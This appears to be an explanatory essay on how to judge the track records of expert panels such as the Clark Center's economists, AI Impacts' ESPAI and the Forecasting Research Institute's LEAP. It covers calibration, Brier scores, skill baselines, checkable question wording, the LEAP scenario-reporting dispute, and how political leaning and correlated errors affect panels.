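# Track records of expert opinion panels and what they imply for polling about AI

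## What expert panels are and what a track record measures

An expert panel is a fixed or slowly changing group of specialists who answer questions repeatedly, and whose organisers publish the answers together. The organisers usually summarise the answers as a single panel verdict, such as the median answer or the share of members who agree. Judging a panel's track record means comparing its past verdicts with its later answers to the same questions and with what happened.

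### A Clark Center poll

The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business runs some of the best-known expert panels in economics. It has polled economists since 2011, at first under the name Initiative on Global Markets (IGM). Its US and European panels together have more than 80 members, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel* page. A separate panel answers questions on finance.

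The first statement in one US poll, the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, was that the use of AI over the coming decade would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates" of inflation-adjusted income per head in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. One panellist took those two decades to run from 2033 to 2053, so the poll seems to date from 2023. Since September 2022 the center has used only two words for the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is big enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", and a "measurable" one has a clear direction, though experts might dispute whether it is substantial.

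Panellists respond to the statement on a five-point scale: strongly agree, agree, uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree. Survey researchers call a statement with an ordered scale like this a Likert item. Panellists can also choose "no opinion". According to a post on the blog Adam Smith, Esq., from the panel's early days, "uncertain" is for someone who knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" is for someone who does not feel qualified to judge. Panellists then rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment or link to research. When the European panel voted on the same statement, John Vickers of Oxford agreed and commented that he took "increase" to mean relative to a world without AI.

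The center publishes every vote under the panellist's name, along with two summaries. According to the Clark Center's *Methodology* page, the unweighted result is a percentage of all members, including those who did not answer. The weighted result excludes those members and weights each vote by its confidence rating. The individual US votes on the growth statement add up as follows.

| Answer | Panellists | Plain share | Sum of confidence ratings | Weighted share |
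|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 18 | 44% | 79 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 19 | 46% | 87 | 50% |
| Disagree | 1 | 2% | 7 | 4% |
| Did not answer | 3 | 7% | – | – |

Nobody chose either end of the scale or "no opinion". Most of the gap between the two summaries comes from the three missing economists. Leaving them out and ignoring confidence gives 47%, 50% and 3%, so weighting by confidence moved each figure by only about a point. In a vote this close, though, one confidence rating can change which answer leads. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and commented, "I am confident that this is uncertain." If she had put 1, the weighted total for "agree" would have led "uncertain" by 79 to 78.

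Panellists use the confidence rating in different ways. Hoxby rated how sure she was of her answer. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth, voting in the European version of the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, agreed with the statement but gave a confidence of 2 because he thought the range of possible effects was wide. A confidence-weighted result treats both kinds of rating as the same.

Because the votes are public, anyone can follow a member's voting over time. The Clark Center's page for one US panellist, *Chad Syverson*, lists his past votes next to the panel's median vote and median confidence. Membership changes slowly. Of the 41 economists on the panel for the growth poll, 35 were still among the 45 listed when the Clark Center asked about AI and unemployment in May 2026.

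### How panels differ from other expert polls

A one-off survey puts its questions to a group once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a large exercise about AI and the US economy. The participants included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters. Researchers can score answers like these once the outcomes are in, but they cannot tell from a single round whether the same people would have answered differently a month later.

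Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and perhaps its reasons, and then answer again, sometimes over several rounds. Their answers tend to converge, partly because of the feedback. In the Clark Center's polls, members vote in a single round and under their own names.

A probability panel recruits its members at random from a population, so their answers can represent that population within a margin of error. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 members of its American Trends Panel about AI and jobs in June 2026 and reports the results as the views of all US adults. The Clark Center did not choose its economists at random. The 44% who agreed about AI and growth were 18 of 41 economists, and the figure has no margin of error for estimating the views of economists in general.

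### Two sources of expert opinion on AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with very similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third wave, in which 2,778 researchers took part. All had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI venues. Some questions used Likert scales, while others asked for a probability or a future year. To keep the survey short, each person saw only part of it. For example, each saw four of 39 tasks that AI might come to do, which gave around 250 estimates per task. Two broader questions concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when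 the same holds for every occupation. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

ESPAI is only loosely a panel, because it surveys recent authors, a group that changes from year to year. A shift in answers between waves may mean that people changed their minds or that different people replied. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

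The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls funded the research, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Most questions ask for a number or a probability by a set date, and members write out their reasons. One asked how much private investment in AI the website Our World in Data will report for 2030. The median expert answered $260 billion, compared with $130 billion in 2024. Naming the data source in advance settles how the outcome will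 be determined at resolution, the point when the outcome is known and forecasts can be scored.

### Stability

Stability is how consistently the same people, or the same kind of people, give the same answer when asked again. Two Clark Center polls are a rough example. In late 2025 the center gave its US panel another statement about AI and growth, this time covering the next ten years. In the weighted results, published in *AI and Growth*, 46% agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The earlier poll's figures were 46%, 50% and 4%. The answers look very steady, although the two statements covered different periods and some of the panel's members had changed.

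A panel's verdict can stay the same even when its members change their answers. Suppose four panellists give an event probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a month later, with no news in between, they answer 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% respectively. The median is 50% both times, but the panellists have moved by an average of 40 percentage points. A check on stability therefore needs the individual answers as well as the verdict.

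A panel is often right to change its answers when there has been news, so low stability counts against it mainly when nothing relevant has changed.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a panel's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a panel gives four events a 75% chance each and three of them happen, its probabilities match the record, but four events are far too few to show that the panel is well calibrated. If each event really had a 75% chance and the events were independent, exactly three would happen only 42% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated panel would look miscalibrated on most sets of four such questions.

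Calibration also ignores whether a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes both into account. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability and square the result. Then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

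Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An "agree" on a Likert item doesn't give a probability, so someone has to convert it into one before it can be scored. Many Clark Center statements are about cause and effect, and those are hard to score whatever form the answers take.

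### Skill and its baselines

Is a Brier score of 0.1 good? On easy questions it may be poor, so the score needs a baseline, a simple rule that a panel should beat. The two main ones are "no change", which takes the present state of affairs as the forecast, and "the recent trend continues". Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the panel removes:

Skill = 1 − (panel error / baseline error)

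A perfect panel has a skill of 1, a panel that does only as well as the simple rule has a skill of 0, and a panel that does worse has a negative skill. Here are four invented questions about the end of a year, with a panel's median probabilities and the "no change" forecast.

| Event by year-end | True now? | Happened? | Panel | Squared error | No change | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
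| Unemployment above 5% | Yes | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| Inflation above 3% | No | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0% | 1 |
| Oil above $80 a barrel | No | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Central bank rate above 4% | No | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.075 | | 0.25 |

The panel's skill is 1 − 0.075/0.25, or 0.7. Its entire advantage over the simple rule came from the question on inflation, the only thing that changed. On the other three questions, the rule was exactly right and the panel scored slightly worse because it hedged.

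The same formula works for quantities, with the distance between forecast and outcome as the error, but the choice of baseline can reverse the judgement. LEAP's median expert forecast that white-collar employment in the US would grow by 2% by 2030, while a continuation of the trend would give 6.8%. If the true figure turns out to be 5%, the experts will have missed by 3 percentage points, "no change" by 5 and the trend by 1.8. The experts' skill would then be 0.4 against "no change" and about −0.67 against the trend. "No change" is an easy baseline to beat for anything that has been growing for years, so a claim of skill means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

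### One quality without the others

Stability, calibration and skill can come apart, as three more invented panels show on the same four questions.

The first answers 90% to every question, every month. Its answers are perfectly stable, but only half the events happened, so it is badly overconfident. Its Brier score is 0.41 and its skill against "no change" is −0.64.

A second panel has a median of 50% on every question. Half the events happened, so its verdicts are calibrated but useless, with a Brier score of 0.25 and zero skill. If its members were the four people who reversed themselves within a month, the panel would be calibrated but neither stable nor skilled.

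The third panel gives 70% to the two events that happened and 30% to the two that did not. Its Brier score is 0.09 and its skill is 0.64, but its probabilities are too timid, since both events it called 70% likely happened and neither event it called 30% likely did. A month later, the panel is asked again and answers 90% and 10%. These answers are less timid and improve its score to 0.01, but the panel is not stable, because it changed its probabilities without any news.

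### Agreement and accuracy

None of these measures depends on how closely the panellists agree. If ten experts all give an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, their forecast scores 0.81, the same score a single forecaster would get for saying 90%.

Agreement among experts is strong evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions where either answer is equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent and all three say yes, the chance that they are right is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If all three took their answer from the same paper, their votes would look the same, but the chance would still be 70%.

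Members of a professional panel are usually somewhere in between, since they share much of their training and read many of the same studies. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found broad consensus on the Chicago panel, particularly on questions with a large literature. One would expect this pattern from people responding to shared evidence, and it makes the consensus about as reliable as that literature.

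The European panel also answered the late-2025 poll on AI and growth. 44% agreed or strongly agreed, 50% were uncertain and 6% disagreed, almost the same as in the US, and the Clark Center called the results "reassuringly similar". The similarity is good evidence that US and European economists hold much the same views, but it is weak evidence about growth, because both groups were reasoning from much the same research about a decade that had barely begun.

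Agreement on a panel would deserve more trust if the panel's near-unanimous verdicts had turned out right more often than its divided ones, and only outcomes can show that. When the Chicago panel was about ten years old, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Research idea evaluate the IGM economic experts panel* suggested checking how well its consensus had held up.

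## Writing statements that can later be checked

The wording of a statement largely determines whether anyone can later compare the panel's verdict with what happened. If a panel forecasts a published number, anyone can see whether the forecast was wrong. A claim about causes is harder to check, and it may never be possible to check a judgement about what is good or credible against an outcome.

### Forecasts, causal claims and judgements

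In 2017 Paul Ryan, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was promoting a tax on companies' cash flow that would apply to imports but not exports. The Clark Center asked its US panel whether the tax would "substantially reduce the US trade deficit within the next few years". The government publishes the trade deficit every month, so on a simple reading this is a forecast of an observable event. Panellists who agreed would be wrong if Congress passed the tax and the deficit was just as large a few years later. Congress never passed the tax, so the forecast could not be tested.

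But "reduce" could also mean "reduce compared with a world without the tax", which is how John Vickers read "increase" in the statement on AI and growth. That makes the statement a causal claim. It could be true even if the deficit rose, as long as the deficit would have risen more without the tax.

Another statement from the same period, that President Trump's new tax plan "would likely pay for itself through higher economic growth", can only be read as a causal claim. Someone who agreed would be wrong if the government would have collected more revenue without the plan.

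The panel also voted on whether the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, had "historically issued credible forecasts" about both parties' proposals. Researchers can calculate the CBO's past errors and test whether they favour one party, but they need judgement to decide how small an error must be for a forecast to count as credible. So two economists could accept the same figures and still vote differently. Either could be wrong about the facts, but no outcome would show that the judgement itself was wrong. The same goes for votes on what a government should do, which also depend on whose gains and losses matter most.

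### The missing comparison

The Clark Center's US page shows 11 statements, most from around the start of Trump's first term. By a rough count, eight are about cause and effect. The sample is small and arbitrary, but it shows why many people doubt that anyone can score an economics panel.

They argue that the effect of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and that only one of the two can be observed. Suppose tax revenue is $3.3 trillion before a tax cut and $3.5 trillion three years later. If revenue would have reached $3.7 trillion without the cut, the cut cost $200 billion a year. If it would have reached only $3.4 trillion, the cut more than paid for itself. The published figures are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the economists who voted "disagree" were right.

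One reply is that some outcomes make a causal claim very unlikely even though nobody can observe what would have happened without the supposed cause. Take the claim that companies with market power were a main cause of the high US inflation of 2021. If inflation then fell while those companies kept all their market power, the claim would look weaker, and how much weaker depends on how surprising that outcome would be if the claim were true. Suppose an economist initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the outcome has a 40% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. After seeing the outcome, the economist should lower the claim's probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, which is far from a refutation. If the outcome had only a 5% chance if the claim were true, the probability should fall to about 6%.

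Those chances are hard to agree on, because energy prices, supply chains and interest rates were all changing too, and a defender of the claim could say that companies only use their market power when demand is strong. Checking a claim this way works best when the claimed effect is very large, because only an equally large coincidence could hide it.

Another approach is to ask the panellists or other economists, years later, which old verdicts were right. They could use studies that did not exist at the time of the vote. Sometimes a consensus does form. For example, many economists came to accept that financial deregulation was partly responsible for the 2008 financial crisis. On many other questions, the profession is still divided decades later. Panellists may also be generous to their own past votes, so outside judges who don't know how the panel voted would be better. Even then, the exercise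 would measure agreement between earlier and later economists, who might share the same mistake.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic evaluation of the Clark Center's record by either method.

### "Substantial" and "measurable"

Panellists in the Chicago polls often complained in their comments about undefined wording such as "greatly increase". In 2022 the Clark Center decided to use only "substantial" and "measurable", which gives panellists a shared vocabulary and makes polls easier to compare. Comparisons with older polls are less reliable, since the border tax statement used "substantially" five years before the center defined the word.

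Under the center's definitions, a substantial effect has to make a difference that matters, but the center does not say how large that difference is or who decides. For the poll on AI and growth, suppose income per head would grow by 1.5% a year without AI. After two decades, an extra 0.2 percentage points a year would leave people about 4% richer than they would be without AI, an extra 0.5 points about 10% richer, and an extra full point about 22% richer. Two economists who both expect an extra half point could vote differently, one "agree" and the other "disagree", because they have different thresholds for a substantial effect.

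"Measurable" also has an odd definition. It depends partly on whether experts might disagree about the word "substantial", and not on whether statisticians could detect the effect. The rule covers only the size of an effect, so a statement can follow it and still lack a date, a data source or a clear comparison.

### The LEAP scenario dispute

LEAP's organisers tried to be much more specific but still ended up in a dispute over what their panel had said. In the first wave, in 2025, they described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the full descriptions, which run to about two pages. These are some of the main differences between the levels.

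| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid advances, though not revolutionary ones | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
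| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Driverless cars | Cannot yet drive everywhere a person can | Can drive everywhere a person can | Also 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

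The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. A capability counted only if AI could do the work about as reliably as a professional, for no more than that person's salary for the same working time.

LEAP asked members what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than asking how likely each scenario was. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, to make that choice in December 2030 and to score the forecasts against the vote.

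The first version of the report nevertheless presented the answers as probabilities. It said the average expert thought there was a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely mirror the slow one. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum also left out the wording about the closest match and gave a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

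Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, and members could not answer "none of these", so someone who expected no further progress in AI would have to choose "slow". Bouchard worried that this would anchor people's answers. Bouchard also objected that the figures were reported without the "best matching" qualification.

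Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" covered worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that the panel could understand this. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, which can also lower the quality of the answers. The team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities. Murphy said some people even thought the slow scenario had already arrived, so critics would disagree about any starting point, but accepted that the report should have included the qualification. LEAP used only one version of the question, so its answers cannot show whether Bouchard was right about anchoring. Testing this would require a split ballot, in which random halves of the panel see different wordings.

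Bouchard then raised the more basic objection that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Murphy defended the figures as a form of intersubjective resolution, which means scoring forecasts against other people's judgements when no outside fact is available.

If an expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, their best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" equals their own probability of rapid progress. LEAP scores the answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by their chances. Suppose the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The share choosing "rapid" will be either 100% or zero, and the weighted average is 23%. If the expert expects the panel to be divided or fallible, the two numbers can differ.

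titotal's blog post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) works through an example with 57 panellists. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it does not. Weighted by those chances, the expected number is about 21 panellists, or 37% of the panel. (The post gives 20 and 35%, but its assumptions lead to the figures here.) An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be predicting about 13 votes. That is the number they expect if rapid progress does not happen, so they would have to think rapid progress almost impossible.

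Probably few people did this arithmetic. As titotal pointed out, the report itself mixed up three questions: how likely rapid progress was, how likely "rapid" was to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would choose it. LEAP asked for the share, a footnote described the panel's most common choice, and the main text gave the likelihood of rapid progress. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, admitted that he had also misread the question.

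Ezra Karger, another co-author of the report, defended the design in correspondence with titotal. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a plain probability would be impossible to score. He also gave the example of Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's view of AI is not very informative, but he may still be good at predicting what his peers will say, and researchers can reward him for that. In reply, titotal said that one number cannot separate a person's view of AI from their prediction of how the panel will vote. A person might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they think the panel is likely to vote at random.

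By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, and titotal agreed that the criticism did not invalidate the rest of the report, but the error does matter for anyone who quotes the 23% on its own.

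A separate survey suggests roughly how members would have answered the direct question. For its study of AI and the US economy, the Forecasting Research Institute described the same three scenarios and asked respondents for their own probabilities. LEAP members answered a shortened version in February 2026, and the median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%. This is close to the original 23%, which fits the suspicion that many members had answered the simpler question the first time. The comparison is loose because the 20% is a median and the 23% is an average, and because more than half a year of AI news separated the two surveys.

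### Letting a later panel decide

LEAP used a panel vote again in spring 2026, for a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Members gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

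This wording avoids the confusion over vote shares, because a majority either agrees or does not, and members can give that event a probability. The vote is also practical because no statistical agency reports whether AI outperforms professionals in every occupation, and a benchmark would cover only part of the definition. A panel can weigh many kinds of evidence, including kinds nobody anticipated when writing the question.

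The weakness is that the panel supplies both the forecast and the answer. If its members share a mistaken idea of what AI can do, they may predict one another's votes perfectly and still all be wrong about AI. Members might also be reluctant to cast a vote that makes their earlier forecasts look bad. A panel voting decades from now would consist largely of different people, who might read the definition differently. LEAP's current plans run only to 2028, two years before even the vote on the three scenarios.

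Outside judges would make the process less circular. LEAP uses them for some questions, such as whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. If human mathematicians report substantial help from AI, five specialists vote on whether its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". LEAP also requires a credible report from the Clay institute; otherwise the answer counts as "no". The institute's prize rules include a two-year wait after publication, so it might not confirm a proof in time if the proof appeared shortly before one of LEAP's three deadlines. Forecasters who were right about the mathematics could then still lose points.

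LEAP does not resolve some of its questions. In one, it asked members to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, from windscreen wipers to the rise of humans. It announced that it would not resolve this question because it was "inherently subjective", and instead offered $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations.

### From a vague claim to a dated question

Almost anyone could claim to have been right about the statement "AI will soon be able to do a programmer's day's work". To make it checkable, the writer has to settle several things in advance.

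1. **The work.** A day's work becomes a software task that takes a human expert at least eight hours.
2. **The standard.** "Able to do" becomes succeeding 80% of the time.
3. **The date.** "Soon" becomes 31 December 2027.
4. **The source.** METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of the longest software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people.
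5. **The fallback.** If METR stops publishing comparable estimates, three named specialists from outside the panel will make one.

The finished question might read: "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, METR will have published a central estimate of eight hours or more for any AI model's 80% time horizon?" LEAP asked something similar in its spring 2026 wave, but had members name the year in which AI would reach eight hours. They also forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the forecast gave a number and a date, readers could see how close this estimate already was to the year-end figure without debating what "soon" meant.

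The new question is much narrower than the old statement. It leaves out parts of a programmer's job such as working out what a client wants, dealing with colleagues and maintaining old code that nobody fully understands. It also leaves out cost, and 80% success may be too low for work where mistakes are expensive. An expert who is right about METR's estimate could therefore still be wrong about programmers.

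The answer also depends partly on the source used to settle the question. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a model will reach the eight-hour mark in time, but thinks there is only an 80% chance that METR will test it and publish the result by the deadline. If the question has no fallback, the expert should answer 72%. A reader who takes 72% as the expert's view of AI will make much the same mistake that appears in LEAP's first report.

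Sources can also be vague or change. For a question about daily use of AI for companionship, LEAP took its starting figure of 6% from a poll that let respondents decide what companionship meant. For a question about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, LEAP showed members a starting figure of 2%, but a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, so the revision alone reduced the implied increase from ninefold to roughly fourfold.

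Asking the broad question together with several narrow ones can limit the loss. For the scenarios, titotal suggested first asking members for their own probabilities, then for the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it came. Researchers could score the answers about the panel, and readers would learn from the first answer what the experts believed.

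## Choosing the panellists

Panel organisers have recruited several kinds of people. The Clark Center picks eminent scholars, who know the research well but often know one another. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who recently published in leading AI venues, including many people who have given little thought to AI's effects on society. A company can survey its own staff, who see things outsiders cannot but may profit from the answer. Organisers can also choose people for their forecasting accuracy, whatever their field. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. LEAP recruits several of these groups and reports their answers separately.

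### Consensus on the Chicago panel

The Clark Center's US panel originally drew equally on seven leading economics departments and included economists of different ages and political persuasions. Gordon and Dahl wanted to know whether such a panel reports the state of the evidence or splits into liberal and conservative camps. They used 2,834 responses to 80 questions, collected between September 2011 and October 2012.

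They combined "agree" with "strongly agree", "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and "uncertain" with "no opinion". A panellist rejected the consensus only by taking the opposite side. For example, one statement predicted that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise economic growth in 2012 by at least one percentage point. Of the panel, 54% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed, so this counted as a consensus. By this generous standard, only 6% of responses rejected the consensus, and 32 of the 80 questions had no rejections. Under a stricter rule, where every answer other than the most common one counts as dissent, 30% of responses dissented.

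Panellists agreed more when there was more research on a question. Questions with a large academic literature had about 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers, and about 8 points fewer rejections of the consensus, than questions with none. The panel split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and uncertainty on the statement that fracking would significantly increase US exports, a subject with little research. Gordon and Dahl rated the size of each literature themselves and acknowledged that this was a judgement call.

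Gordon and Dahl then looked for camps in several ways. Panellists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely than others to agree. They also used clustering methods, which sort people into groups with similar answers, but found only three or four individuals who stood apart from the rest and from one another. Finally, they labelled one answer to each question about redistribution or market failure as typical of the pro-market Chicago tradition. If there were camps, some panellists would choose that answer nearly every time and others hardly ever, but the differences in how often panellists chose it were no larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.70).

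### A political dimension in the same panel

*Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy, 2016) studied the same panel with more data (nearly 200 questions up to May 2016) and did find a political pattern. It used principal components analysis, which looks for answers that tend to go together. If economists who favour school vouchers also tend to doubt the value of fiscal stimulus and oppose a higher minimum wage, the method places all three questions on one dimension and gives each economist a position along it.

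The main dimension ran from support for free markets to support for government intervention and accounted for 10–12% of the variation in 47 panellists' answers. To check that this was not luck, the researchers shuffled the answers to each question among the panellists 1,000 times and never got a dimension as strong. They also analysed an earlier and a later set of questions separately. The 31 panellists who appeared in both had similar positions each time, with a correlation of 0.85.

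Economists working at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley tended to be more interventionist than those at Chicago, Stanford and Yale. Panellists with ties to Republican administrations or conservative think tanks were more pro-market. Current department and political ties together accounted for 43% of the variation in panellists' positions. Economists who shared more coauthors held more similar views. Where panellists had studied made no clear difference, which suggests that departments hire like-minded people more than they train students to think alike.

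These findings are compatible with economists not forming camps. If ten economists were spaced evenly from the most to the least pro-market, a clustering method would have no gap at which to divide them. But an economist's view on vouchers would still help predict their view on stimulus, and principal components analysis picks up this kind of link. Gordon and Dahl's test of pro-market answers could have detected such a pattern, but they had fewer questions and chose in advance which ones should reveal ideology. Some of the questions they chose may have had little to do with ideology, which would have weakened the pattern.

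Van Gunten and colleagues also questioned how much the panel's consensus meant. They called some of the statements put to the panel "softball" items, such as those on the drawbacks of the gold standard or of Cuba's state-run economy. On 30% of the items, no panellist took the side opposite the most common answer. An organiser can therefore make a panel look united or divided by choosing what to ask.

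This dimension explains only a tenth of the variation, but it was strongest on the minimum wage, the 2009 stimulus, the bailouts of banks and carmakers, and Obama's health care law. Readers have good reason to ask who was on the panel when the questions cover subjects like these.

### Does the panel need political balance?

In the blog post *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that the IGM panel's members seemed to lean heavily Democratic, though the organisers had no public data on their politics. Asked about the 2009 stimulus, 92% had agreed that it lowered unemployment. More than half thought its benefits exceeded its costs, a third were uncertain and fewer than a sixth disagreed. Caplan thought these answers resembled what non-experts would give if two-thirds of them were Democrats.

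The comparison works better for the second question, on costs and benefits, where the split could plausibly reflect party. On the first question, a lay panel could not come close to 92% agreement that the stimulus had created jobs if a third of its members were Republicans and most of them denied it. Caplan's impression of the membership also has some support. Van Gunten and colleagues found ten panellists who had held posts in Democratic administrations and only two who had held posts in Republican ones, although four others were senior fellows at the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution.

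Caplan wanted the organisers to disclose members' political allegiances and perhaps reweight the votes to match the politics of the general public. Suppose 30 panellists lean Democratic and ten lean Republican, and 60% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans agree with a statement. The unweighted result is 52.5% in favour. If each party gets half the weight, the result falls to 45%, and one Republican changing their answer moves it by 5 points.

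Whether reweighting would improve the verdict depends on why economists hold their political views. If studying economics made them Democrats, reweighting would discard some of what they had learned. Caplan thought that most had picked a party long before they studied economics. But he had found in earlier research that economists still largely agreed with one another after he controlled for party and ideology. Political balance might therefore change fewer verdicts than his complaint suggests.

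Caplan also suggested asking about policies that politicians might debate in five or ten years, before economists become attached to one side. This would not require anyone to classify the panellists.

### How shared errors shrink a panel

Political leaning can lead panellists into the same mistakes, just as shared training and reading can. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* panellists make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between any two members' errors is *r*. The variance of the average error is then the variance of one member's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With *m* independent members, it would be multiplied by 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that the panel is worth:

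m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3 between members, a panel of 40 is equivalent to 40/12.7, or about 3, independent members. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 40 to about 8.

Recruiting people who make different mistakes improves a panel much more than recruiting more of the same kind of people. If the correlation between panellists' errors is r, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent members, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. At that correlation, expanding a panel from 40 to 400 people would raise its equivalent only from 3.1 to 3.3 independent members. A panel of 20 economists and 20 engineers, with a correlation of 0.3 within each profession and none between them, would be equivalent to about 6.

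Nobody can calculate *r* from the votes alone, because an error is the gap between an answer and the truth. Gordon and Dahl report an average correlation of 0.083 between two panellists' answers, after adjusting for how the panel as a whole responded to each question. A mistake shared by all 41 economists would therefore not show up in this figure.

AI panels mix professions. In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry gave similar forecasts, and the few differences were rarely statistically significant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and the US economy, all five groups, from economists to the public, had a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth. If they all started from the same familiar growth figures and added a little for AI, polling five groups would provide little more information than polling one.

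### How ESPAI and LEAP recruit

For the 2023 wave of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After they removed addresses that failed, 18,459 remained, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. In a pilot, offering $50 had raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do, but then the bias can be large. Suppose 15% of the people invited respond, and 40% of them hold some view, compared with 30% of everyone else. The true figure is then 31.5%, and the survey is off by 8.5 points. The usual worry about ESPAI is that people who fear AI are more likely to respond, which would inflate its estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad.

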